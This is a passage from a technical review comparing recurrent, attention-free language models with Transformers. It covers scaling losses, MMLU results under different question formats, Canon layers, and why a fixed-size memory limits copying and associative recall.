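| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.895 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
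| Pure Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 0.941 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Hybrid | 1.077 | 0.891 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |

Pure Gated DeltaNet's lead over the Transformer shrinks from 6.5% at the smallest size to 0.7% at the largest. Mamba-2 starts slightly ahead and ends 5% behind. The hybrid's lead also shrinks, from 6.8% to 1.9%. Recurrent models may not pull further ahead as they grow, and they don't all scale alike.

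Models in the same column of the table differ somewhat in their true parameter counts, and each figure comes from one run. Most of Mamba-2's deficit appears in the last step, from 760 million to 1 billion parameters, so a single unusually good or bad run could account for much of the deficit.

### How far the curves can be trusted

Merrill and colleagues also calculated the lowest loss each architecture could reach with a given amount of computation. They used the $6ND$ rule for all three, so their figures, unlike Beck and colleagues', don't account for the recurrent models' layers needing less computation.

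| Operations | Transformer | Pure Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid | Hybrid minus Transformer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.57 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.12 | 3.10 | 3.04 | −0.11 to −0.05 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.78 | 2.76 | 2.71 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| 10²¹ | 2.51 | 2.49 | 2.46 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| 10²² | 2.31 | 2.27 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 |
| 10²³ | 2.15 | 2.10 | 2.12 | −0.17 to +0.11 |

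The largest of the small runs used about 10²¹ operations. The hybrid's lead is clear up to 10²⁰ operations, but the interval for that lead includes zero from 10²¹ on. Pure Gated DeltaNet is never more than 0.05 ahead of the Transformer, and its intervals include zero at every budget.

The finished Olmo models provide a test of the extrapolation. For the two models with 7 billion parameters, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, the predicted losses were within 0.28% of the real ones, an error of about 0.006, even though the curves were fitted to models with at most 1 billion parameters. For Olmo 3 32B, a Transformer, the predicted loss was 2.05 and the real loss was 2.02, an error of 1.69%. That error is almost as big as the projected difference between the architectures at 10²² operations, where the hybrid's loss is 0.042, or 1.8%, lower than the Transformer's.

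The 32-billion-parameter Transformer also did better than its curve predicted, and part of that error may come from the learning-rate schedule, which differed between the small experiments and the large runs. A hybrid of that size might have beaten its own prediction by as much, in which case the gap would remain, but Merrill and colleagues didn't train one. They also trained no pure Gated DeltaNet model with more than 1 billion parameters, so the attention-free curve has had no such test.

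## Standard benchmark scores at 7 to 8 billion parameters

Two studies have compared the benchmark scores of attention-free models and matched Transformers at 8 billion parameters. In the first, from NVIDIA, Mamba-2 did as well as the Transformer on common sense after 1.1 trillion training tokens but scored little better than guessing on MMLU. After 3.5 trillion tokens, it had nearly caught up on MMLU and was ahead on average. In the second, by Allen-Zhu, three attention-free models all beat the plain Transformer on MMLU after only 1 trillion tokens. The most likely reasons for the disagreement are differences in training data and learning rates.

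### NVIDIA's matched models

Waleffe and colleagues trained a Transformer with 8.5 billion parameters and two attention-free models with about 8.2 billion, one using Mamba layers and the other Mamba-2 layers. The Transformer has 32 layers, each with attention and a feed-forward part. The Mamba models have no separate feed-forward layers and need 56 layers to reach a similar size. All three trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, which were 70% English, 15% other languages and 15% code.

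The models also differ in smaller ways. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026), a reanalysis of the models NVIDIA released, points out that the Transformer and NVIDIA's hybrid use different normalisation and nonlinear functions, and that only the Transformer explicitly encodes each token's position. The pure Mamba models match the hybrid in these respects. The comparison is therefore between complete designs, not only between attention and recurrence.

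The researchers then trained a second Transformer and a second Mamba-2 model on 3.5 trillion tokens. They left out the original Mamba, which had trained almost three times more slowly than Mamba-2. They ran MMLU without examples (zero-shot) and with five solved questions in the prompt (five-shot).

| Test | Transformer, 1.1T tokens | Mamba-2, 1.1T tokens | Transformer, 3.5T tokens | Mamba-2, 3.5T tokens |
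|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 69.2 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.6 |
| PIQA | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| HellaSwag | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.2 | 75.1 | 73.3 | 75.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.1 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 48.1 |
| Average of these five | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| MMLU, zero-shot | 38.3 | 28.9 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| MMLU, five-shot | 46.3 | 29.2 | 50.1 | 48.7 |

After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 is within 2 points of the Transformer on every test of common sense and school science. On five-shot MMLU, it trails by 17 points and scores close to the 25 expected from guessing. The original Mamba scores 28.0, no better than Mamba-2. Putting five examples in the prompt raises the Transformer's MMLU score by 8 points but hardly changes Mamba-2's.

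### One question in three formats

A model can fail MMLU because it doesn't know the answers or because it can't handle the form of the questions. To find out which was the case, Waleffe and colleagues gave the models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens the same test in three formats. In each format, the model's answer is the continuation to which it gives the highest probability. One question would look like this:

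| Format | Prompt | Continuations compared |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Which planet has the shortest year? A. Venus B. Mars C. Mercury D. Earth. Answer: | "A", "B", "C", "D" |
| Choice text | Which planet has the shortest year? A. Venus B. Mars C. Mercury D. Earth. Answer: | "Venus", "Mars", "Mercury", "Earth" |
| Cloze | Which planet has the shortest year? Answer: | "Venus", "Mars", "Mercury", "Earth" |

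The scores depended heavily on the format:

| Format | Examples | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 38.3 | 28.6 | 28.9 |
| Standard | 5 | 46.3 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| Choice text | 0 | 33.5 | 27.4 | 28.5 |
| Choice text | 5 | 46.6 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Cloze | 0 | 37.3 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| Cloze | 5 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 38.2 |

In the cloze format, Mamba-2's five-shot deficit shrinks from 17 points to 1, and the original Mamba ties with the Transformer. The attention-free models therefore seem to have learned about as many of the relevant facts as the Transformer. The cloze format probably understates how much all three models have learned, because many multiple-choice questions make little sense without the choices.

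Waleffe and colleagues suggest that the Mamba models have trouble routing information about each choice to a single letter. In the example, the model has to identify Mercury as the right answer, connect it with the letter before it in the prompt, and output "C". Attention is well suited to this because it can look up the earlier tokens directly.

The letters can't fully explain Mamba-2's low score, because it does almost as badly in the choice-text format, which doesn't require one. It scores 30.7 there, compared with 46.6 for the Transformer. Removing the list of choices from the prompt, while still comparing the same four answers, raises Mamba-2's score to 38.2 and lowers the Transformer's to 39.2. One possible reason is that a phrase becomes more likely once it has appeared in the text. Listing the choices makes all four more likely, so the model has to connect the question with one particular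 item to pick the right answer. Mamba-2 would then have trouble using the list whether the answer is a letter or a phrase.

The same problem could lie behind Hawk's deficit on MMLU, if De and colleagues listed the choices in their prompts.

### Catching up by 3.5 trillion tokens

After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 trails the Transformer by only 1.4 points on five-shot MMLU and leads by 1.6 on the zero-shot version. Judging by Madaan and colleagues' repeated runs, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and both gaps are less than twice that. On the table's other five tests, Mamba-2 leads by 2.5 points on average. Its average on those tests is 2.1 points higher than after 1.1 trillion tokens, while the Transformer's is only 0.3 higher.

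Waleffe and colleagues conclude that pure Mamba models need substantially more training to learn the multiple-choice format. But for the longer runs, they also switched to a different dataset, increased the batch size from 256 to 1,024 sequences per training step, and raised the peak learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0003. Any of these changes could have helped Mamba-2 more than the Transformer. Zuo and colleagues, for example, found that Mamba is more sensitive to the learning rate than Transformers are.

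The longer runs give better evidence about training length because all their models used the same dataset and training settings. NVIDIA's hybrid trailed the Transformer on five-shot MMLU until about 1.5 trillion tokens, then overtook it. Pure Mamba-2 scored below the hybrid throughout, so it must have trailed the Transformer for at least as long before nearly catching up with it.

The models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens were also tested on six other benchmarks. Mamba-2 led the Transformer by 6.0 points on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, by 2.2 on OpenBookQA and by 2.0 on Natural Questions. The two roughly tied on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Mamba-2 trailed by 1.8 points on RACE and 1.5 on SQuAD, which both test reading comprehension. This is only weak evidence that Mamba-2 has trouble with passages, because the deficits are small and PubMedQA, where it led, also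 supplies a text to read. Over all 12 tests, Mamba-2 averaged 54.7 and the Transformer 53.2.

### Allen-Zhu's 64 runs and Canon layers

Allen-Zhu later compared more architectures and controlled their design more closely. Of the 64 runs, 16 trained Llama-type Transformers, and 48 trained Mamba-2, gated linear attention or Gated DeltaNet. The standard versions of these recurrent models differ in how they divide their parameters as well as in how they update their memory. Allen-Zhu noted in an earlier paper of the same series that the recurrent layers have half as many parameters as the feed-forward layers in gated linear attention, but the same number in Gated DeltaNet. In the new runs, all three recurrent models divide their parameters the same way. At 8 billion parameters, each of their recurrent layers stores 1,048,576 numbers.

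Allen-Zhu also changed the output gate in gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. This gate scales each channel of the recurrent layer's result, and it usually needs a full matrix that can take up a third of the layer's parameters. Allen-Zhu replaced that matrix with the product of two narrow matrices that have less than 1% as many parameters, and made the rest of the layer larger. The benchmark scores are therefore for improved versions of both models.

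Half of the runs included Canon layers, Allen-Zhu's name for the small layers that mix each token with the three before it. The name refers to the musical form in which a melody returns at fixed delays. A Canon layer computes

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, and $w_j$ is a learned vector with one weight per channel for the token $j$ places back. Suppose a channel has the value 2 at the current token and 6 at the previous one. If $w_1$ is 0.5 for that channel and the other weights are 0, the result is 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.

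Each block can have Canon layers in up to four places: before the attention or recurrent layer, after the projections that produce its inputs (such as queries, keys and values), before the feed-forward layer, and inside the feed-forward layer. Together they add at most 0.15% to a Transformer's parameters. At 8 billion parameters, the Transformer with Canon layers reached the plain version's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer training tokens. Allen-Zhu also restricted the Transformer's position encoding to a quarter of each head's dimensions, which may account for some of that reduction.

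Even without Canon layers, all three recurrent models contain a short convolution after the input projections. The plain Transformer is the only model in the comparison with no built-in way of mixing neighbouring tokens.

The table shows the results at 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The average covers 13 tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, including MMLU. Each model was trained at two learning rates, and the table shows the better score for each test.

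| Model | Average | MMLU | Average with Canon | MMLU with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Llama) | 66.9 | 60.6 | 67.7 | 62.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 67.3 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 61.6 |
| Gated linear attention | 67.6 | 61.3 | 68.0 | 63.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 68.0 | 63.1 | 68.2 | 64.0 |

Without Canon layers, the recurrent models lead the Transformer by 0.4 to 1.1 points on average, and Gated DeltaNet leads on MMLU by 2.5 points. Canon layers cut Gated DeltaNet's average lead to 0.5 points and put the Transformer ahead of Mamba-2. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the plain Transformer's perplexity is 9.60, worse than the recurrent models' 9.36 to 9.47. With Canon layers, the Transformer has the lowest perplexity at 9.19, practically tied with Gated DeltaNet at 9.20. Some of the recurrent models' advantage over a plain Transformer therefore comes from mixing neighbouring tokens,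 which a Transformer can also do with almost no overhead.

The smaller models give some idea of the trend. This table shows Gated DeltaNet's lead over the Transformer, in points:

| Parameters | Average | MMLU | Average with Canon | MMLU with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 3 billion | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 8 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Gated DeltaNet keeps its lead at every size. On MMLU with Canon layers, the lead halves between the smallest size and the largest, but score selection may account for some of the drop. At the two smaller sizes, Allen-Zhu selected from three learning rates for the recurrent models and two for the Transformers, which gave the recurrent models a better chance of a high score by luck.

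These leads are too small to show that recurrence is better than attention on such tests. According to Allen-Zhu, MMLU scores fluctuate by 2 to 3 points from one checkpoint to the next. The recurrent models at 8 billion parameters also trained with batches a third as large, so they had three times as many updates from the same number of tokens. Allen-Zhu thinks this favored them. The results do rule out a large deficit for these models on zero-shot MMLU.

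In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments with artificial data, linear recurrent models with Canon layers stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than Transformers. Most of the 13 tests depend heavily on knowledge stored in the weights, so such an advantage could make up for recurrent models' weaknesses elsewhere.

### Why the MMLU deficit disappeared

After 1.1 trillion tokens, NVIDIA's Mamba-2 trailed the Transformer by 17 points on five-shot MMLU. After slightly fewer tokens, Allen-Zhu's led by 1.

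The number of examples in the prompt explains part of this, because Allen-Zhu ran MMLU zero-shot and the Transformer couldn't benefit from solved questions. But NVIDIA's Mamba-2 trailed by 9.4 points even when tested zero-shot. Both studies used the same evaluation software, whose standard version of MMLU compares the answer letters, so an easier question format doesn't explain the rest.

The training data is a more promising explanation. Allen-Zhu used the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, a web dataset from NVIDIA. To build this part, Su, Kong and colleagues (*Nemotron-CC*, 2024) selected the best web pages and had a language model write questions and answers about them. Some of the questions are multiple-choice, and their answers give both the letter and the text of the right choice. About 0.5 trillion of the 1.1 trillion tokens in this part of the dataset come from the question-writing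 step. Allen-Zhu's models therefore had a great deal of practice with questions like those in MMLU, while NVIDIA's Mamba models seemed to lack practice with the format.

When Su and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Transformer design on five different web datasets, with 1 trillion tokens each, its MMLU score ranged from 42.4 to 59.0. But in a separate experiment, replacing half of the repeated copies of high-quality pages with synthetic text raised the score only from 53.4 to 53.6. A Transformer that can already handle the test's format has little to gain from more practice, so recurrent models might still benefit much more, but Su and colleagues didn't train any.

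Low learning rates may also help explain Mamba-2's deficit. Allen-Zhu searched a wide range and settled on peak rates of 0.002 and 0.003 at this size, 20 to 30 times the 0.0001 used in NVIDIA's shorter runs. The gap nearly closed in NVIDIA's runs with a higher rate. If a low rate slows Mamba-2 more than the Transformer in learning the format, better tuning could have removed much of the deficit.

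Allen-Zhu's version of Mamba-2 also has feed-forward layers, which NVIDIA's lacks. NVIDIA's model reached 48.7 on MMLU without them, so Mamba-2 doesn't need them to do well, but they may have helped Allen-Zhu's version learn the format sooner. No published experiment separates the effects of data, learning rate and feed-forward layers. Together, though, Allen-Zhu's results and NVIDIA's longer run suggest that the 2024 deficit came from slow learning rather than a fixed limit of attention-free models.

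Differences in training data also weaken one argument for the importance of tuning. Allen-Zhu's plain Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC baseline, but some of that gap may come from the data. For the baseline, Su and colleagues took 73% of their tokens from the web dataset and the rest from code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia.

### Falcon Mamba 7B and xLSTM 7B

Two attention-free models released for general use also have scores on harder benchmarks. Falcon Mamba 7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, uses the original Mamba layers and was trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. *xLSTM 7B* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2025) describes an xLSTM model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. Neither model has a matched Transformer for comparison, so the scores reflect differences in data and tuning as well as architecture.

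Beck and colleagues published scores for both models and several Transformers. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten choices per question, and the MATH scores cover only the hardest competition problems. All scores are plain accuracies, unlike the adjusted scores reported earlier for RecurrentGemma.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
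| Falcon Mamba 7B (attention-free) | 5.8 trillion | 62.2 | 22.9 | 42.9 | 3.9 |
| xLSTM 7B (attention-free) | 2.3 trillion | 57.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 3.6 |
| Llama-2 7B (Transformer) | 2.0 trillion | 46.8 | 18.6 | 34.9 | 1.3 |
| DCLM 7B (Transformer) | 2.6 trillion | not reported | 31.2 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 7B (Transformer) | 6 trillion | 64.0 | 29.3 | 42.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Transformer) | 15 trillion | 66.3 | 32.5 | 46.5 | 4.2 |

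Falcon Mamba and Gemma 7B were trained on similar numbers of tokens. They tie on BIG-Bench Hard. Falcon Mamba trails by less than 2 points on MMLU but by more than 6 on MMLU-Pro. Gemma has over a billion more parameters, which may account for some of the difference.

The closest comparison for xLSTM is DCLM 7B, a Transformer named after the web dataset that supplied about 94% of xLSTM's training text. xLSTM was trained on about 12% fewer tokens and scores 7.0 points lower on MMLU-Pro and 4.5 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard. It scores slightly higher on MATH, perhaps because the last stage of its training included mathematics and question-answer data.

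Both attention-free models trail these Transformers most on MMLU-Pro. The reason may be that its questions list up to ten choices, which would make the test especially hard for a model that has trouble using a list in the prompt. This is a guess, and checking it would require a version without the choices, to separate the effect of the format from that of the knowledge and reasoning the questions require.

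Zuo and colleagues present Falcon Mamba as evidence that an attention-free model can match leading Transformers. On six older benchmarks it averaged 64.1, compared with 62.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. This lead depends on TruthfulQA and the mathematics test GSM8K, where Falcon Mamba was ahead by 9.1 and 4.6 points. It trailed by 4.3 points on MMLU. Its TruthfulQA score rose by 16 points in the last stage of training, when the developers added educational web pages, synthetic text and a small amount of instruction data. Its GSM8K score also rose sharply in that stage.

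Falcon Mamba also averages higher than Llama 3.1 8B on six harder tests, 15.0 to 13.8 on the adjusted scale. The lead depends on a test of following instructions, where Falcon Mamba scored 33.4 and Llama 12.7. On the other five tests, Falcon Mamba averages 11.4 and Llama 14.0. Zuo and colleagues accept that Mamba may still trail Transformers at learning from examples in the prompt when both are trained on the same data.

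Early versions of xLSTM are another sign that attention-free models can need a lot of training to do well on MMLU. Beck and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter versions on 160 billion tokens, varying only the number of heads. These versions scored between 29.2 and 37.8 on MMLU, and the one with the smallest memory scored highest, so a shortage of memory probably doesn't explain the low scores. The full model reached 57.8 after training on 14 times as many tokens, with question-answer data in the last stage. Transformers can also score low on MMLU, as OLMo-7B did with 28.6 in the same set of tests.

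### Abilities outside the matched tests

Neither NVIDIA's 12 matched tests nor Allen-Zhu's 13 include mathematical word problems, programming or following instructions, though people use language models for all three. The evidence on these abilities at this size comes from models without a matched Transformer. Falcon Mamba's and xLSTM's developers report some results on mathematics but none on programming.

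Most of the matched tests also have the model choose from a fixed set of answers. Among NVIDIA's 12, only Natural Questions and SQuAD require the model to write an answer, and those answers are short. A model can do well on such tests without being able to write a long, consistent text. Allen-Zhu deliberately tested models before any chat or reasoning training, so the results don't show how well recurrent models respond to such training. Few of the tests depend on exact details from a long prompt, and both studies found much larger deficits when they tested recall directly.

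Multi-step reasoning is also hard to compare at this size because none of the models tested could do it reliably, so even a perfectly matched comparison can't show which architecture would be better at it after more training. Allen-Zhu gave the models three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Every recurrent model scored within 5 points of that, and only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50%. Their advantage mostly vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

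## Why a fixed-size memory makes recall hard

Recurrent models can match Transformers on standard benchmarks and still fail to repeat a fact from the prompt. A fixed-size memory limits how much text a model can recall, and training can't remove that limit. But the limit is too high in modern recurrent layers to explain failures on prompts of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Those failures probably have more to do with learning. A recurrent model has to learn which details to keep as it reads, and its layers are also poor at picking one item out of several.

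### The copying theorem

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest recall task, copying. A model reads $L$ random tokens from an alphabet of $D$ symbols, then a marker that signals it to reproduce them in order. All $D^L$ possible strings are equally likely.

The definition of a fixed-memory model requires only a finite set of possible states, a rule that computes the next state from the current state and token, and a rule that computes the output from the state. The model can have any number of parameters and do any amount of computation at each step. The definition covers RWKV, Hawk, Mamba and the LSTM. It also covers Griffin, because its total memory is bounded, but not hybrids with global attention.

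If the memory holds $b$ bits, it has $2^b$ possible states, and the theorem is

$$\Pr[\text{exact copy}] \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

The proof is a counting argument. The model's state after the copy marker determines the first token it writes, that token and the state determine the next state, and so on. Each state therefore leads to exactly one output string. With $2^b$ possible states, the model can produce at most $2^b$ different strings, so it copies at most that many of the $D^L$ inputs correctly.

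A model therefore needs at least $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits to succeed half the time. A string of 100 random letters contains about 470 bits. A model with 460 bits of memory would correctly copy fewer than one such string in a thousand.

Ordinary text needs far less memory than random tokens because much of it is predictable. A model with Olmo 3's loss of 2.17 could in principle store text like its test data at about 3.1 bits per token, compared with about 15.6 for random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

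### How a small Transformer copies

Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a Transformer with two layers can copy very long strings. To find the next token, it takes the last $n$ tokens it has generated, finds the same sequence in the input, and outputs the token that follows that sequence. The first layer gives each position a key that encodes the $n$ tokens before it and a query that encodes the $n$ most recent tokens. The second layer attends to the position whose key matches the query and returns the token at that position.

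This method can fail only if the same run of $n$ tokens appears twice in the input. For random strings, the probability of a repeat is less than $L^2/D^n$. For a string of 1,000 letters, that is under 8.4% with runs of five and under 0.33% with runs of six. Adding one token per run makes the method work for strings several times as long, so the Transformer's width only has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

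The Transformer does this with a KV cache that grows in proportion to the text. Jelassi and colleagues point out that this is close to the least memory any model could use for the task. The theorem therefore shows that any fixed memory eventually becomes too small, not that recurrent models waste memory.

### Learning to copy

Training may not find a solution even when a proof shows that the model can represent it, so Jelassi and colleagues trained Transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters, and a smaller LSTM, to copy random strings of letters. On strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed about 10 times as many examples as the Transformers, and the LSTM needed about 100 times as many. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the Transformers, and the LSTM never learned the task.

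The researchers then trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens until every model copied them perfectly, and tested the models on longer strings. Accuracy for Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. A Transformer with a position encoding taken from the proof stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 tokens. It also seemed to have learned the method in the proof. When the researchers inserted repeated runs of tokens into the input, its accuracy held for runs of up to four tokens and began to fall at five.

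The theorem can't explain Mamba's difficulties in these experiments. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, while each of Mamba's 24 layers stored at least 32,768 numbers. Mamba's memory was easily large enough to hold the strings, but the model needed far more training to use it.

### Associative recall and the loss gap

People rarely ask a model to copy random letters, but ordinary text constantly requires a smaller kind of recall. If an article introduces an engineer called Priya Raman, the model should give "Raman" a high probability as the next word after a later "Priya". Researchers call this associative recall, because the model has to retrieve a value ("Raman") that appeared earlier with a key ("Priya").

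Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, estimated how much this skill contributes to differences in loss. They trained Transformers and several attention-free models on 10 billion tokens of the Pile. In the test text, they then marked every token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the same text. They left out pairs that had occurred more than 1,250 times in training, since a model might simply have memorised those. The marked tokens made up 6.4% of the text. Their share of the loss gap is

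$$\text{share} = \frac{0.064 \times \text{loss gap on repeated pairs}}{\text{loss gap on all tokens}}$$

On average, repeated pairs accounted for 82% of the gap between the Transformers and the attention-free models. The share ranged from about 40% for a simple convolution to 100% for RWKV-4.

The table shows perplexity for two pairs of models. The second pair comes from *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by many of the same researchers. It also used 10 billion tokens of the Pile.

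| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Repeated pairs | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 360 million | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV-4 | 351 million | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Transformer | 1.33 billion | 7.26 | 1.74 | 8.10 |
| Mamba | 1.32 billion | 7.48 | 1.96 | 8.29 |

On repeated pairs, the smaller Transformer typically gave the right token a probability of about 51%, and RWKV-4 about 26%. The loss gap on these tokens is therefore ln(3.82/1.98) ≈ 0.66. Because they make up 6.4% of all tokens, they add 0.042 to the gap in average loss. This is slightly more than the whole gap of 0.036, because RWKV-4 was a little better than the Transformer on the other tokens.

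For Mamba, repeated pairs account for only about a quarter of the gap with the Transformer, if they again make up 6.4% of tokens. The 82% figure therefore mainly describes designs from before 2024 and may greatly overstate the share for newer recurrent models. The method also counts only exact repeats, so if a text gives a fact in one wording and later relies on it in another, the token that depends on the fact counts as "other".

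*Zoology* also explains why RWKV-4 does so badly here. Its decay is fixed after training, so the effect of distance on a token's weight can't adapt to the text, even though two mentions of a name may be ten tokens apart in one paragraph and four hundred in the next. Arora and colleagues proved that models of this kind need to get wider as the text gets longer, while attention doesn't. In their experiments, a 70-million-parameter Transformer predicted repeated pairs better than a 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena model, which also mixes tokens in a fixed way.

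Researchers had missed this problem because they tested new designs on an artificial version of associative recall, which the designs solved perfectly. Each text in that version contained only one question, always in the same position, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues proposed a harder version called multi-query associative recall. The model reads pairs such as K 7, P 2, T 9 and then has to give the values for several keys in a new order, such as P (2), T (9), K (7). The vocabulary is larger than the width of the model, and the distance between a pair and its question varies.

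### State size against recall

In the follow-up, Arora and colleagues used the multi-query task to measure how recall depends on the amount of memory. They trained six kinds of model on sequences of 256 tokens with 4 to 64 pairs, then tested them on sequences of 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. For each kind, they varied the settings that determine how much the model stores during generation.

Within each architecture, a larger state almost always gave better recall. Attention had perfect recall, but its memory grew with the text. The researchers also proved that, to solve the task exactly, any recurrent model needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text.

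Recall depended on a model's design as well as its state size. With the same amount of memory, Mamba recalled more than the other existing designs, while Hyena and a related model, H3, did much worse. The researchers then built a model, Based, that combines linear attention over the whole text with exact attention over a window of about 64 tokens. It recalled more than Mamba at the same state size. Neither part worked well alone, because linear attention seemed too imprecise to compare neighbouring tokens and the window couldn't reach distant ones. Griffin similarly combines one component for distant tokens with another for nearby ones.

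The trade-off also appears in language models trained on ordinary text. At 1.3 billion parameters, the Transformer, Based and Mamba scored similarly on common-sense tests (47.6, 46.7 and 46.8). But on FDA, which tests extracting information from documents, the Transformer scored 73.2, Based 24.4 and Mamba 12.9.

### Keeping the right details before the question arrives

The RWKV-4 prompt experiment suggested that recurrent models do better when the question comes first. One reason is that the task then requires less memory. To look up one number in a list of 200 names and phone numbers, a recurrent model only has to remember a name and then one number if the question comes first, but it has to remember the whole list if the question comes last.

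Jelassi and colleagues tested this directly by giving small models a string of tokens and a short run from it, then asking for the tokens that followed that run in the string. When the run came after the string, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than the 30 tokens they had seen in training, while Transformers lost only a little accuracy on strings of up to 100. When the run came first, the recurrent models were perfect on longer strings too, and beat two of the Transformer variants. Only the order differed, so this is much cleaner evidence than the RWKV-4 experiment.

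*Just read twice* (2024) proposes giving the model the whole prompt twice to improve recall. On the second reading, the model's state already contains the question, so it can search the text for the answer. This doubles the number of tokens to process, but a recurrent model's computation per token doesn't rise with length, so on very long texts a second reading requires less computation than it would for a Transformer.

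Chain of thought may help a recurrent model make better use of the information in its state, but in principle it can't recover anything the state has lost. In the copying proof, everything the model writes follows from its state at the end of the prompt, even if it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. If two prompts with different answers leave the model in the same state, it will produce the same reasoning and the same answer for both, and one of them will be wrong. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024) accordingly treats retrieval from the prompt as the key bottleneck for recurrent networks. A model can get around this bottleneck only by going back to the text, through a second reading, a search tool or a global attention layer.

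### How much one layer can hold

A seven-digit phone number has ten million possible values, so it contains $\log_2 10^7 \approx 23.25$ bits. Two hundred such numbers contain about 4,650 bits. If each number is paired with a name that takes two tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256, the names add about 6,800 bits, for a total of roughly 11,400 bits.

In Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models, a single recurrent layer stores 1,048,576 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 16.8 million bits, about 1,500 times what the phone book needs, and each model has 32 such layers. Even if noise left only one usable bit per number, one layer would still have 90 times the space needed. A layer of the 7-billion-parameter Hawk stores only 5,632 numbers, but that is still about 90,000 bits. Yet attention-free models of this size make many errors when they look up numbers in much shorter lists.

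Raw capacity does overstate what a layer can use, because stored pairs interfere with each other. Each layer in Allen-Zhu's gated-linear-attention and Gated DeltaNet models has 32 heads, with keys of 128 numbers and values of 256. As a rough model, treat all keys and values as random vectors of length one, and suppose that a head simply adds each new pair to its matrix. A query for one key then returns the right value at a strength of 1. Along the direction of that value, $N$ other pairs add noise with a typical size of

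$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{128 \times 256}}$$

With 200 stored pairs, the noise is about 0.08. If the head also stored a pair for each of 2,000 tokens of background text, the noise would rise to 0.25, but the correct value would still be easy to distinguish.

Fading does more damage. If the head keeps 99.9% of its memory at each token, then after 2,000 tokens the right value has a strength of only 0.14, and the noise from everything stored since is about 0.12. The fact is hard to distinguish from the noise in that head, although the matrix has more than enough room for it.

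A gated model can avoid this if it stores little from unimportant tokens and lets its state fade very little while reading them, but it has to learn during training which tokens matter. The calculation also suggests why a larger state improves recall even when the model is far from running out of bits. A larger matrix spreads the noise over more entries, so the model can be less selective about what it stores.

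### Slow learning as an alternative explanation

Allen-Zhu argues that recall failures on short prompts probably come from slow learning rather than a shortage of memory. In the birth-year test, five years from a range of 60 contain only about 30 bits, plus whatever the names require. A Transformer keeps every token automatically, but a recurrent model has to learn to retain the names and years while hundreds of tokens of unrelated text pass through its state.

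Some of Allen-Zhu's results fit this account well. With no background text, every recurrent model answered at least 99% of the questions correctly, so the models could do the task and match a name to a year. With 500 tokens of background, their scores on birth years fell as low as 72.5%, but they still scored at least 99.4% on a standard test that hides one artificial sentence with a "magic number" in unrelated text. A seven-digit magic number contains about 23 bits, not much less than the five birth years together. The main difference may be that the artificial sentence stands out from the text around it, while a birth year looks like any other detail. The comparison isn't perfect, because the birth-year test also requires the model to keep five names apart.

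Jelassi and colleagues' copying experiments support this, since Mamba did learn to copy 300 letters, but only after about 100 times as many examples as a Transformer needed. Allen-Zhu found something similar with artificial training data designed to teach lookup. A Transformer with Canon layers quickly became almost perfect at following chains of stated links, while recurrent models with the same layers struggled to reach 99% even on chains of one or two links. This suggests that recurrent models learn the skill slowly even when training data is designed to teach it, which gives some reason to doubt that better data alone would close the gap.

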